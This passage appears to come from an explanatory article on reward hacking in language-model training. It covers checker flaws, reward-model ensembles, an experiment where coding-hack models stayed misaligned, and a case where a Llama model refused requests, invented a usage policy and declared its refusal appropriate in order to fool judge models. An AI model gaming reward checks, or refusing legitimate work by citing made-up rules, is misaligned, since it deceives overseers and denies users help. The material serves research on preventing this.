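This suggests fixing the checker flaws that a model can exploit on many tasks before the ones it can exploit on few. In one comparison, two repairs removed the same number of checker errors, but removing the error shared across tasks left the model's true accuracy higher than the other repair did, by 38 percentage points at the larger learning rate and eight points at the standard one.

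Larger models can often tell kinds of task apart, which weakens the protection. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment on models that had learned to hack coding tasks, standard RLHF made the models behave well in chat, but they remained misaligned when programming, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. More chat prompts, however varied, would presumably not have helped much.

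### Several reward models

Using several reward models can stop the exploit from being the highest-scoring answer, which a diverse policy can't do. In the earlier example, suppose three reward models all give honest answers 0.6, and only one has the flaw, so it gives the exploit 1 while the other two give it 0. The exploit's average score is then 0.33, so training selects against it. If two of the models share the flaw, the average is 0.67 and training favors the exploit again.

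The judges therefore need different weaknesses, and training them separately may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested an existing ensemble method on a summarisation task, using three reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The resulting policy had a win rate of about 6%, compared with 60% for the paper's own method, which used a single reward model. This doesn't rule out ensembles in general, since GARDO used disagreement between differently trained reward models to decide which images to penalise.

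Even judges from different developers can share a weakness. Liu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model against a small reasoning judge. The model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request had supposedly broken, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This fooled both the training judge and the much larger gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning the training judge had learned to imitate. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training and preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.
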